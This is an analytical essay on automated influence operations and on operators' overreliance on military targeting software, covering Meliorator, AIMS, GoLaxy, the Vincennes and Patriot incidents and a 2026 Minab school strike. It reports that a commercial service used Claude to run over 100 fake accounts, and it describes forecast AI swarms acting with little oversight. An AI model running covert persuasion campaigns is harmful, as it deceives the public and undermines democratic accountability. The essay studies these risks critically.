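*What's Wrong with Automated Influence* (Benn and Lazar, 2022) defines automated influence as the use of AI to collect and analyse people's data in order to deliver targeted interventions that shape their behaviour. The definition covers ordinary online advertising as well as propaganda. Unlike most advertising, covert campaigns hide who is speaking.

The operator of an automated influence campaign uses the control panel to set an outcome, which software then pursues. For example, a government might want fewer people in a neighbouring country to support a new naval base. Its operator enters the audience (adults in that country) and the desired belief (that the base is a mistake). The software finds people who are discussing the base, drafts posts and publishes them through accounts that appear to belong to local residents.

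*State-Sponsored Russian Media Leverages Meliorator Software for Foreign Malign Influence Activity* (2024), a joint advisory by the FBI and other US, Dutch and Canadian agencies, describes one such panel in detail. Affiliates of RT, the Russian state broadcaster, used Meliorator to run invented people on X, formerly Twitter, through an administrator panel called Brigadir. One tab held "souls", the false identities. The operator picked a type of person, and the software filled in whatever the operator left blank, such as location, politics and biography. Another tab held "thoughts", automated actions like posting, commenting or liking that one soul or a group of them could perform.

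A thought was a ready-made routine that the operator could run on many accounts at once. The operator also settled much of what an account would later post by choosing its type of soul, which shaped the topic and framing of its messages. In July 2024, the US Justice Department acted against the operation by seizing two domain names and searching almost a thousand accounts, according to The Record.

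Operators of Advanced Impact Media Solutions (AIMS) could generate posts by entering keywords and choosing a positive, negative or neutral tone. An Israeli group known as Team Jorge demonstrated the system to undercover journalists in 2022 (Andrzejewski, 2023, *Team Jorge*). In one demonstration, the group's leader, Tal Hanan, entered four words about the Chadian president's brother and asked for ten negative tweets, which appeared twelve seconds later. The group had a catalogue of more than 30,000 profiles. Hanan denied "any wrong doing".

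The third system, GoPro, belongs to GoLaxy, a Beijing company that grew out of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. Researchers at Vanderbilt University obtained nearly 400 pages of GoLaxy's internal documents and began releasing them in 2025, according to the university's *AI propaganda has arrived* (2025). The documents describe GoPro as a "smart propaganda system". In the design for one part of it, the operator enters keywords, important accounts, dates, a platform and a region, and the software returns a group of matching accounts. The operator can then see how active the group is, what it talks about, and how many followers and posts each member has. GoLaxy claimed to have identified more than 3,000 main participants in the argument over Hong Kong's national security law among 180,000 Hong Kong accounts it monitored.

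| Panel | What the operator sets | What the software supplies | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meliorator | Types of false person, and actions for groups of them | Missing personal details, and the topic and framing of messages | Government analysis of the software |
| AIMS | Keywords and tone | Finished posts | Demonstrations to undercover reporters |
| GoPro | Keywords, key accounts, dates, platform and region | A group of accounts to study, and help with drafting | Company documents |

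GoLaxy disputes what the documents seem to show. It told reporters that it was not creating a bot network and had done no work on Hong Kong or elections, according to The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025). The newspaper also reported that it was unclear whether GoPro had ever generated and distributed propaganda automatically. Current and former officials had little doubt that the Chinese government endorsed the firm's operations, but Defense One notes that nobody has publicly confirmed direct government control.

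### How much runs by itself

GoLaxy's internal documents describe a less capable operation than its reputation suggests. A script for a presentation to the academy's leaders says that about 50 people were working on the system and had built up several hundred automated accounts, but that the system still fell short of what the state needed. The plan for 2021 calls GoPro an operating platform centred on people and includes ten research papers among its targets. On this evidence, GoLaxy looks more like a laboratory trying to win customers than an operation already shaping opinion across a region, although it may have made progress since then.

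Other Chinese firms sell panels that mainly direct human workers. Ohlberg (2026), in *Outsourcing Influence*, describes the "Army Dog" commenter management system, whose administrators assign tasks, hand out talking points, coordinate when and where people comment, and track their activity. A rival product's main features are monitoring staff, simplifying their tasks and evaluating their performance. Ohlberg concludes that semi-autonomous systems are still the most common and that fully autonomous ones seem to be mostly in testing.

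AI developers have seen both arrangements. OpenAI reported that a user apparently linked to Chinese law enforcement had tried to draft a status report with ChatGPT. The draft mentioned 300 operators in a single province. By contrast, Anthropic reported in April 2025 that a commercial influence service had used its model Claude both to write content and to decide when more than 100 fake accounts should comment, like or share. The Diplomat's *For Beijing’s Foreign Disinformation, the Era of AI-Driven Operations Has Arrived* (2025) describes the GoLaxy files as a small part of a larger body of activity and cites other China-linked cases that OpenAI, Meta and the analysis firm Graphika exposed that summer.

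Schroeder, Cha, Baronchelli and colleagues expect automation to go much further. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science* in January 2026, describes groups of AI agents that keep stable identities, remember past exchanges, adapt to people's reactions and pursue a shared objective with little human oversight. Such a swarm could make a fringe view look like a consensus. Its operator would have little to do except state the objective and decide when to stop. This is a forecast by specialists, and the cases that AI developers have described so far involve more human work.

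There is little public information about American programmes. The Intercept reported in August 2025 that US Special Operations Command was looking for AI agents that could increase the scale of its influence operations abroad, but this doesn't show whether the command has any. GoLaxy's documents cite a list of DARPA projects as evidence of an American lead, but they describe one of those projects as an effort to find and remove political bots and another as an effort to block phishing.

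### What the counters count

Engagement, meaning likes, comments, reposts and similar reactions, is the usual proxy for influence, and GoLaxy's panel is designed around it. For each account in a group, the database stores the number of followers, posts, reposts and comments, along with the previous day's numbers, so the panel can show what changed. These tables have no field for what the account's owner believes. GoLaxy claims elsewhere that it can infer people's political leanings, but inferences from posts don't cover people who read without posting.

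A weekly report on Taiwan that GoLaxy wrote in December 2023, six weeks before the presidential election, has the same limitation. GoLaxy counted 634,448 items of online opinion, but about 85% were interactions such as likes, comments and views, and most of the rest came from media outlets. These items aren't a sample of voters, however many there are. GoLaxy expected the third-party candidate, Ko Wen-je, to be marginalized. He finished third, but with 26% of the vote. One forecast can't settle how useful such counts are.

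Some measures can rise while the thing they stand for falls. A 2024 specification for another GoLaxy monitoring system ranks politicians by a "focus index":

focus index = 10 × items that mention the politician / items for the top five politicians

Suppose a politician has 300 of the top five's 1,000 items one week and 200 of 500 the next. The index rises from 3 to 4 even though the politician received a third less attention. An operator who watched only the index might repeat what she posted in the second week.

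Fake accounts also distort the engagement numbers. Meliorator had a type of account for liking content that others had already shared, and its accounts could repeat one another's messages. Unless the panel separates the campaign's accounts from everyone else's, part of the engagement it reports comes from the campaign itself. Real reactions are ambiguous too, because a comment that ridicules a post counts as much as one that agrees with it.

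Team Jorge offered a count of this kind as proof of its power. Undercover journalists asked it to spread a hashtag falsely announcing the death of Emmanuel, an emu popular online. The group's fake accounts did so, and the journalists used the hashtag to identify more of the accounts and trace about 20 other campaigns. The test confirmed that the group controlled the accounts and could produce activity on request. It didn't show that the hashtag affected anyone who saw it, let alone that the same method could influence voters.

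The group also claimed to have worked on 33 presidential campaigns, 27 of them successful. Even if true, this doesn't show that its work decided the results, because clients who can pay millions may already be the favourites. The group also sold hacking, and OCCRP's *Hacks, Bots and Blackmail* reports that journalists verified its access to the messaging accounts of important political targets. Stolen messages could therefore have contributed more to a victory than the AIMS panel did.

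How misleading the counts are depends on the outcome the operator wants. Ohlberg points out that even simple bot networks can censor a discussion by flooding it at a sensitive moment. The number of posts is a fairly good measure of success when an operator wants to make a protest hard to find, and she can check the result by searching for the protest, but it is a very poor measure when she wants people to doubt the protesters.

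### Few readers and persuasive machines

Many exposed campaigns had hardly any audience. In 2022, Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory studied a network of covert pro-Western accounts that Meta later linked to people associated with the US military. Most posts they reviewed received no more than a handful of likes or reposts, and only 19% of the covert accounts had more than 1,000 followers. GoLaxy's documents describe an attempt to use Elon Musk's praise of China's pandemic policies to build support for them. According to The New York Times, the effort seems to have made little difference, and public opposition eventually forced the government to change course.

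Reaching people doesn't necessarily change their views or votes. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) matched a survey of about 1,500 Americans with the tweets from Russian accounts that they could have seen before the 2016 election. One percent of users, mostly strong Republicans, accounted for 70% of the exposure, and the researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. The study covered one platform and predates modern language models, so it can't rule out effects elsewhere or later.

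Controlled studies give a very different impression of what AI can do. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donations matter because they measure behavior, whereas many persuasion studies measure only stated opinions.

Both sets of findings can be true because a study starts with people who have agreed to take part, while a campaign has to find its readers and hold their attention. Returning to the naval base, suppose the panel reports two million views in a month. All the rates below are invented:

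| Step | Assumption | Number left |
|---|---|---|
| Views on the panel | | 2,000,000 |
| Views by real voters in the country | 10% of views | 200,000 |
| Different voters reached | Ten views each | 20,000 |
| Voters who read with care | 5% of those reached | 1,000 |
| Voters who change their minds | 4% of careful readers | 40 |

A researcher who recruited 1,000 attentive voters and persuaded 40 of them would correctly report an effect of four percentage points. But a campaign that reached only those 1,000 people in a country of five million voters would have persuaded fewer than one voter in 100,000. Doubling the software's persuasiveness would raise the number persuaded from 40 to 80. The operator would gain far more by finding more readers, and most of these campaigns appear to fail at that step.

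She also couldn't detect the change. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points, or 150,000 voters in this country. Support for the base could fall by a point after a scandal over its cost, and she might credit her posts. To isolate their effect, she would need a comparable group who hadn't seen them, which a covert campaign on an open platform rarely has.

The gap between the two kinds of evidence may narrow. Meliorator could answer direct messages but generally didn't, to limit the need to respond in real time, so it lacked the back-and-forth that debaters and canvassers rely on. A language model can answer immediately and in many languages. Ohlberg expects generative AI to ease the shortage of foreign-language staff that has held back Chinese campaigns. Small effects can also matter in a close election or a small community. Past failures are therefore reasonable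 evidence about past systems, but weaker evidence about systems that hold long conversations with willing people.

### Compared with a targeting centre

A targeting centre and an influence panel both turn a broad aim into many small actions. Staff at a targeting centre can at least inspect the damage and compare it with the order, even if they hit the wrong building or the strike doesn't help to win the war. An influence operator sees only reactions from accounts whose owners she can't question.

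Feedback about the real outcome also arrives late. Drone video can show the effects of a strike soon afterwards, whereas an election may be months away and produces one result with many causes. The operator can therefore hardly perform the last of Sheridan's five functions, learning from the result, but can quickly learn which posts attract reactions. GoLaxy described its planned system as a closed loop that includes a human and ends with an evaluation of effects, but the loop can correct only the errors it measures.

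Hiding who runs a campaign removes another source of correction, because people affected by a post that is false or harms a bystander don't know whom to tell, and outsiders can't examine the panel. Much of what is known about GoLaxy and AIMS comes from a leak and from reporters who posed as customers. An audit log could record who chose an audience and when, but an operator who wants to deny the campaign has a reason not to keep one. Benn and Lazar argue that the main problem with automated influence is a crisis of legitimacy, which goes beyond any wrong that one message does to one person.

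No general rule requires a named person to approve each post, whereas an operator of the Maven Smart System requests approval from the chain of command before ordering a strike. One of Hanan's associates claimed that a single operator could hold 300 AIMS profiles and have a whole country repeating a message in two hours. If each profile posted only once in that time, the operator would have 24 seconds to check each post, close to the 20 seconds that sources reported for each name on the Lavender list. In practice, the operator would probably approve a campaign's keywords and tone and let the software run it, with little or no review of what it says to any particular person.

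## Why do operators accept wrong recommendations, and what helps?

Operators accept wrong recommendations when they trust a machine that is usually right, when they stop looking for problems it hasn't flagged, or when they have no time to check. The screen may also show nothing that would reveal the error. In experiments, making operators judge for themselves first, practise on cases where the machine fails, and take longer over a decision helps somewhat. None of these would reliably expose an outdated record, which appears to have been central to the US missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026.

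### Bias, complacency and lack of time

Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking for oneself, leads to two kinds of error. In a commission error, the operator acts on a wrong output even though other information contradicts it. For example, the coastguard officer's software might label a fishing boat as a smuggler's, and she might send a drone after it even though she can see the nets on camera. In an omission error, the operator misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it. The officer might miss a dinghy landing in plain view of another camera because no alert sounded.

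Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured omission errors in 1999 among students doing a simplified flying task. Some students had an aid that announced events, and everyone had accurate gauges. On six events that the aid failed to announce, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without one.

Complacency means checking too little because the system seems reliable. An operator can be complacent for months before it leads to an error. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, people flew a simulator by hand while automation monitored the engines. They noticed 82% of the automation's failures when its reliability varied, but only 33% when it stayed constant. The psychologist Neville Moray objected to calling every such miss complacency. An operator who rarely checks a dependable gauge may be dividing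 her attention sensibly, and she is complacent only if she checks less often than the gauge's record justifies.

An operator who lacks time may know that she should check. The audit log can help distinguish lack of time from complacency. If she approved a plan during a quiet hour without opening it, it is reasonable to suspect complacency. If requests arrived faster than anyone could read them, warning her about overtrust would not help, and her employer would have to reduce the requests or add staff.

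### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. Crew members reported that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards them and gaining speed.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's investigation, compared these reports with the data recorded by the ship's Aegis system. The aircraft had been climbing steadily and sending a civilian transponder code. Fogarty found that Aegis had worked as designed. He thought stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of the data may have played a major role.

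The displays made a misreading easier. The large screens showed each aircraft's position and course, but its altitude appeared only as a number on a smaller readout. To tell whether an aircraft was climbing, an operator had to remember the previous number and compare it with the new one during a gun battle. An arrow beside the number would have made the comparison unnecessary.

Some later analysts suspect another cause. The computers on several ships shared radar tracks, and the system had changed the airliner's track number and given the old one to a distant aircraft that was descending. Anyone who asked about the old number would have received that aircraft's data instead of the airliner's. The report of an F-14 may also have come from confusion with another aircraft, because an operator seems to have left his identification equipment trained on the airport, where it could pick up a military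 aircraft's signal.

The crew of the Vincennes expected an attack and overlooked correct data, so training them to doubt the machine could have made matters worse. Writers sometimes use the incident as an example of automation bias, but it is a poor one because the crew didn't follow a wrong output. Captain Will Rogers also had little time. He decided to fire about three minutes and forty seconds after he first learned that the aircraft might be a threat, while also directing the fight against the gunboats.

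The disaster led the Navy to fund research on decisions under stress. One result was a prototype display that directly addressed the failure on the Vincennes. It plotted each aircraft's altitude and speed over time so that operators could see the trend. It also listed the evidence for and against treating the aircraft as hostile, which made contrary evidence as visible as the rest.

### The Patriot shootdowns

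The Patriot crews of 2003, by contrast, believed their computer when it was wrong. According to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry into the loss of the Tornado, the Patriot's software classified the returning aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The inquiry considered the criteria for that label too broad for the threats in Iraq. The Patriot's identification query also went unanswered, probably because the Tornado's transponder had failed.

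The crew therefore saw what looked like a missile flying at their radar, and no sign that it might be a friend. They had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence. The inquiry found that they were fully trained, but that the training had covered generic threats instead of those specific to Iraq and had not taught them to spot false alarms. Much of their communications equipment was still in transit, so they lacked a wider picture of the airspace. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

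On this account the crew chose to fire, so the 15-second veto period that Cummings and colleagues criticise can't be the whole explanation. Automatic fire seems to have mattered more in the loss of the F/A-18 ten days later. Paul Scharre writes in *Army of None* that Patriot radars were tracking a nonexistent ballistic missile when an officer ordered a battery to ready its launchers. Someone had earlier set the battery to automatic mode, so the order caused it to fire, which nobody had intended.

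The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack, but the war involved nine ballistic missile engagements and about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. With thousands of friendly flights for every enemy missile, even rare misclassifications were likely to endanger friendly aircraft. John Hawley, a psychologist who studied the shootdowns for the US Army, also blamed training that consisted largely of rote drills. Crews learned the steps of an engagement but had little practice deciding when to overrule the computer.

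### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*. Iranian state media put the total at 168. The main account of the Pentagon's inquiry comes from unnamed officials who took part in it. They described a series of smaller failures rather than one catastrophic decision. Many other reports repeat the same few investigations, so agreement between outlets is weaker evidence than it seems.

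The school stood on land that had been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 it was walled off from the base and had separate entrances. A 2018 image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. American records still listed the building as military. ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026), citing The New York Times, reports that US Central Command created the target coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

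At least one analyst had noticed the changes and recorded them in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database that informs targeting. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises an earlier Los Angeles Times report, adds that staff reviewed the building several times but nobody updated the database. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years late.

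Planning for the war then left less time to find the mistake. The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming first blow, and officials told the Los Angeles Times that this shortened the schedule for finalising targets. In earlier conflicts, staff had spent hours preparing lists of proposed targets, and Maven reduced much of that work to several minutes. This figure is for preparing the lists, so it doesn't show how long anyone spent on the school.

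Fewer people were also available to look for civilians. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the staff of several civilian-harm teams by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people, according to people with direct knowledge of the cuts. Central Command's team went from ten members to one. Officials involved in the inquiry said that no one from these teams reviewed the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because planners had decided not to involve them. Such reviews had become routine but were never mandatory, and it is unclear whether one would have raised doubts about the school. It is also unclear whether Central Command used target vetting, a separate optional procedure that checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target.

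The officials also said that some Central Command personnel relied too heavily on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent information. Why they expected this is unknown. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. Both accounts could be right, because software can do everything its contract requires while its users believe it does more. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts said such misunderstandings are common.

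If the officials are right, the staff made an omission error, because they saw no warning about the school and concluded that the record was sound. A commission error is harder to establish, because no public account describes how the record appeared on screen or whether it included the date of the last image. If the screen showed "Revolutionary Guard facility, image seven years old", an officer who approved the strike ignored a clue, but if it showed only "Revolutionary Guard facility", the officer could have read it carefully and still approved the strike.

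On 17 September 2026, a fact-finding mission appointed by the UN Human Rights Council reached the harsher conclusion that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime. It said the US knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly (The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*). The mission also concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile (Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*).

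The mission reported that the US relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, whereas the officials said the building's classification was outdated. Both accounts could be true, but they would call for different checks. A recent satellite image could show that a building has become a school, but it would reveal little about whether a particular man is inside.

The US has not publicly accepted responsibility. A senior administration official said that the country "does not target civilians", and the White House and State Department rejected the UN report. President Trump said in July that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what happened. But *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress in May that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American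 missile. ARY News overstated the Pentagon's position in March when it wrote that the Pentagon had accepted responsibility, because its source was a preliminary finding that the Pentagon had not published.

By late November 2026, the Pentagon had not released its report on the Iran school strike. Officials said it had been nearly complete for several months. In October, sources said Hegseth's advisers planned to hold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, while the Pentagon said the investigation was continuing (The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*). On 22 November, 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), citing The Atlantic, reported that the causes of the strike remained unexplained. Until the report appears, outsiders can't check the officials' version against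 the evidence.

### Who trusts the machine too much

In 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published the largest experiment on this question, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After a first answer, participants could receive advice attributed to a human analyst or to an AI, and could then change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn measured how often participants switched and compared this with their knowledge and experience of AI.

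People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little experience were the most likely to overtrust it, and overtrust levelled off among those with the most experience. People's responses also depended on how difficult the task was and how competent the adviser was said to be.

The participants were members of the public who differed in many ways besides their experience of AI, so the result doesn't prove that training moves a person along the curve. But if the pattern holds for soldiers, the Army's eight-hour course on Maven could turn sceptical beginners into overconfident users unless it includes cases where the software is wrong.

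Colin Holbrook and colleagues found strong deference in a more violent task, also in 2024. Participants saw a series of images, decided whether a target was an enemy or a civilian, and chose whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their decision in most cases, which made them considerably less accurate. The images flashed by so quickly that participants had good reason to be unsure, and nobody told them the advice was random. The robot's advice was also much worse than that of any system a military would knowingly buy.

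Professional knowledge offers limited protection against a language model's mistakes. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave six written cases, with advice from a language model, to 44 doctors who had been trained to use AI. One group saw only correct advice, while the other saw deliberate errors in three cases. Diagnostic reasoning scores averaged about 85% in the first group and 73% in the second, although all the doctors were free to ignore the advice. This is consistent with the deference that Nguyen and colleagues found towards their chatbot.

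None of these participants were targeting staff working on live operations. The Air Force's DASH experiments did involve military personnel, but the published results cover the speed and quality of plans, not how often battle managers accepted bad ones. Organisers could easily measure this by including some unworkable plans and counting how many are accepted.

### Showing age and confidence

A display that shows how far to trust each recommendation can help. John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter tested this in 2006 with 30 pilots and an imperfect aid for handling ice on an aircraft. Pilots who saw the aid's confidence change from moment to moment stalled less often because of ice than pilots who knew only its overall reliability, and they were more likely to reverse a response that wasn't working. Language models can express doubt in words. In a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 404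 people answered medical questions, and those who saw answers beginning with phrases like "I'm not sure, but" agreed with the system less and were right more often.

But the number has to measure what is in doubt. A detector can report 98% confidence that a picture shows a certain building, but that figure doesn't cover who uses the building. At Minab, the doubtful item was an old record, so the useful warning would have been about its age. "Last image reviewed seven years ago, new walls and entrances since then" would give the officer more to act on than the age alone, which seems to have confused people in the convoy experiment.

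Warnings about the age of target data stop being useful if most records are old. The Decoder reports that some target data in Syria was 10 or 20 years old in the mid-2010s. If 600 of 1,000 proposed targets carried an age warning, staff would soon learn to click past it. Comparing old and new images, or automatically checking the records against public maps, might reduce the 600 to a few dozen that staff could examine properly.

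Palantir has since added a function to Maven that rechecks the underlying intelligence and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that it has already caught some anomalies. The repair is sensible, but it also gives staff a better reason to take the absence of a flag as a sign that the intelligence is sound. If the function catches 90% of stale records, the other 10% will reach people who have reason to believe the software has checked them. The screen should therefore state which checks the software ran and which it could not run.

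### Judging first

An operator who decides before seeing the machine's recommendation has something to compare it with. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this idea in 2021 with 199 people who chose healthier ingredients for meals. One design required a decision before the recommendation appeared, another made people wait for it, and a third showed it only on request. Together, these designs reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations, but didn't eliminate it. People gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that helped them most.

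Participants in the experiments by Holbrook and by Nguyen also judged first, but many still abandoned correct answers. In a study of 19 veterinary radiologists by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022), those who recorded a provisional answer were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right, and less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Judging first seems to make people hold on to their own view, which helps only when that view is correct.

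For fixed targets, the method would work best if the first judgement used different evidence. An analyst could have described a recent image of the Minab site without seeing the label. Painted walls and play markings would probably have led her to write "school". The interface would then have shown the old classification and stopped the process because the two didn't match. If she had seen the label first, she might have explained away the football pitch as a facility for sailors.

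At three minutes per image, this would take 50 hours for 1,000 targets, or about one eight-hour shift for six analysts. That is feasible before a planned campaign but would be impossible for a ship under attack.

### A second reviewer

Adding a second person is the most familiar remedy, but the experimental support for it is weak. In a 2000 study, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues compared two-person crews with people working alone. The crews were just as likely to follow wrong instructions from an automated aid and to miss events that it didn't announce. Both crew members had the same aid, and each may have relied on the other to check it.

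The source of reviewers' information matters more than the number of reviewers, as an invented example shows. Suppose a system makes 100 wrong recommendations. In 80 of them, the screen shows some sign of the error, and each reviewer independently notices three quarters of these. In the other 20, the screen looks normal.

| Who checks | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 60 | 40 |
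| Two reviewers with the same screen | 75 | 25 |
| One reviewer, then one with separate records that reveal half of the hidden errors | 85 | 15 |

The third row assumes that the second person also sees the screen and reads it as well as the first. Her separate records let her catch ten more errors, which nobody could find from the screen alone. Real pairs would probably do worse than the table suggests, because two people who share a screen and a deadline tend to make the same mistakes.

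Many people already work on a target like Minab, from intelligence analysts to launch crews. If they all start from the same classification, their many approvals may amount to only one real check. A civilian-harm team would have been a more useful second reviewer, since its work includes mapping a target's civilian surroundings. But even the officials who regretted its absence couldn't say that it would have caught this error.

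### Seeded errors and training on failures

People overlook problems more often when they are rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search cluttered pictures for an object. They missed about 7% of the objects when half the pictures contained one, and about 30% when only one in a hundred did. Airports counter this by inserting fake images of weapons into the X-rays that screeners watch, then telling the screeners whether they noticed them.

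A targeting or drone centre could do the same by seeding false recommendations among the real ones. Suppose an operator reviews 400 recommendations a day and one in 200 is wrong, so she sees two errors. Adding 20 false ones would raise the share of errors from 0.5% to about 5%, which would give her more reason to check each recommendation. Reviewing the added ones at 72 seconds each would take 24 minutes of her day.

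The seeds also measure how well she checks, which a count of approvals can't do. If she catches 14 of 20, her rate is 70%, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. If she catches 70 of 100 over a week, the range narrows to between 60% and 79%. Her commander would then know that she misses roughly three in ten errors of that kind.

Seeding false cases among real ones is dangerous where weapons are involved. The software must remove every seeded case before an order goes out, and an operator under pressure may dismiss a real anomaly as another test. Like Bainbridge's simulators, seeded cases also prepare operators only for the kinds of error that someone anticipated. A set of only misidentified vehicles would not prepare anyone for a school with an outdated label.

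Practice in a simulator avoids the first of these dangers. In 2008, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Some experienced the aid's failures during training, while others only heard that it could fail. Those who experienced failures checked the aid's advice significantly more often afterwards, but the training didn't reliably prevent people from following a wrong diagnosis. In Skitka and colleagues' study of crews, instruction about automation bias reduced commission errors but left omission errors unchanged.

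The omission result matters more for Minab, because staff reportedly expected a warning that the software was not built to give. Training for Maven could at least include a list of what the software doesn't check, followed by exercises in which a record is wrong and the software doesn't flag it. This would cost little, but it's unclear whether it would change behaviour on the first day of a war.

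### Slower approval

Extra time helps only if the operator uses it to check. Charvi Rastogi and colleagues reported in 2022 that people with longer to decide moved further away from an AI's wrong answers. They suggested giving people more time on cases where the software's confidence is lower. That rule is efficient when the software's confidence is a good guide, but it would have given operators less time on the Minab record if the system had assigned it high confidence. A better rule for adding time would combine the age of the evidence, the harm a mistake could do, and whether anyone could reverse the action.

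Operators can also get used to waiting out a forced delay without reviewing the recommendation. If the "approve" button stays grey for 30 seconds, some operators will use the time to open the next case. The interface could instead ask for a small piece of evidence, such as the date of the newest image or the source that confirms the building's current use. An operator can't fill in those fields without looking, and the answers make the audit log more informative than a record of clicks.

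The risks of delay differed greatly between the three disasters. The captain of the Vincennes had less than four minutes because an aircraft was approaching his ship. The Patriot crew had about one minute. The building in Minab had stood in the same place for years, and its conversion into a school had been visible from space for most of a decade. The urgency of striking it came from the plan for the opening day, which a commander could have changed by holding back targets whose records nobody had recently confirmed. That would have meant a smaller first strike and possibly more Iranian forces able to respond.

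### People also err without machines

Defenders of decision-support systems point out that people also make deadly targeting errors without them. In May 1999, before anything like Maven existed, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. Officers had used a faulty method to locate the intended target, a Yugoslav arms agency. The databases that should have exposed the mistake still listed the embassy at its former address, and an intelligence officer's doubts didn't stop the strike. In August 2021, a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians after a misidentification. Better software could plausibly have caught the Belgrade error, and might have caught the one in Minab if somebody had connected the analyst's note to the target database.

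Experiments support part of this defence. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. An organisation can therefore gain from a decision aid even while its staff overtrust it. But the results also undermine the assumption that a person who approves the output will catch the machine's errors and add none of their own.

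Error rates also leave out the number of decisions. Suppose staff working by hand choose 1,000 targets and get 5% wrong, which makes 50 errors. With software, they get only 3% wrong but choose 3,000 targets in the same time, which makes 90 errors, nearly twice as many. A commander could hold the total at 50 by approving no more than about 1,670 targets, or by using some of the saved time for checks that bring the error rate below 1.7%.

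## Who answers for the outcome, and what do the rules require of the interface?

Commanders and states are legally responsible for attacks they carry out with automated systems, whatever software they use. Proving a case against them is harder, because much of the evidence depends on what the interface recorded and whether the armed forces release those records. US policy and EU law both set requirements for the operator's interface, but the US directive may not cover software that only recommends targets, and the EU law excludes military systems. UN talks ended in November 2026 with a plan to draft rules on autonomous weapons but no commitment to make them binding.

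### A strike on a relief depot

Suppose a commander orders his staff to cut the enemy's fuel supply within two days and forbids strikes on schools, hospitals and relief agencies. Software from an outside supplier ranks 120 storage sites by how much fuel each probably holds. The commander gives one analyst two hours to approve or reject the sites, which allows one minute per site.

The third site on the list was a fuel depot until a relief agency moved in six months ago, and the database still lists it as a depot. The ranking ignores the age of records, a limit the supplier mentions in its manual. The analyst approves the site, and the strike kills nine relief workers.

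Nobody in this chain intended the result, and each has an excuse. The commander had forbidden such strikes, the analyst saw what looked like a valid target, and the supplier had disclosed the limit.

### The responsibility gap

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that it is fair to hold people responsible for a machine's actions only if they can predict and control them. Nobody can fully predict a machine that keeps learning, so neither its maker nor its operator meets that condition. Society must then either give up such machines or accept some harms for which no one is responsible.

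Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He held that a war can be just only if someone can answer for the deaths in it, and he considered three candidates. The programmers can't foresee what an autonomous weapon will choose and may have warned the buyer about the risk. The commanding officer can't control the choice. Nobody can punish the machine, because it can't suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

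Matthias's argument fits only part of the depot case. If the supplier trained its ranking on past data, no engineer decided that this depot should come third, and nobody could have predicted that particular error. But anyone who had read the manual could have predicted that old records would cause some errors. Similarly, a driver who speeds through a village is responsible for the danger even without knowing who will step into the road. Sparrow's argument applies less directly because a person approved the target, but it is stronger if one minute was too short for her to make a meaningful decision.

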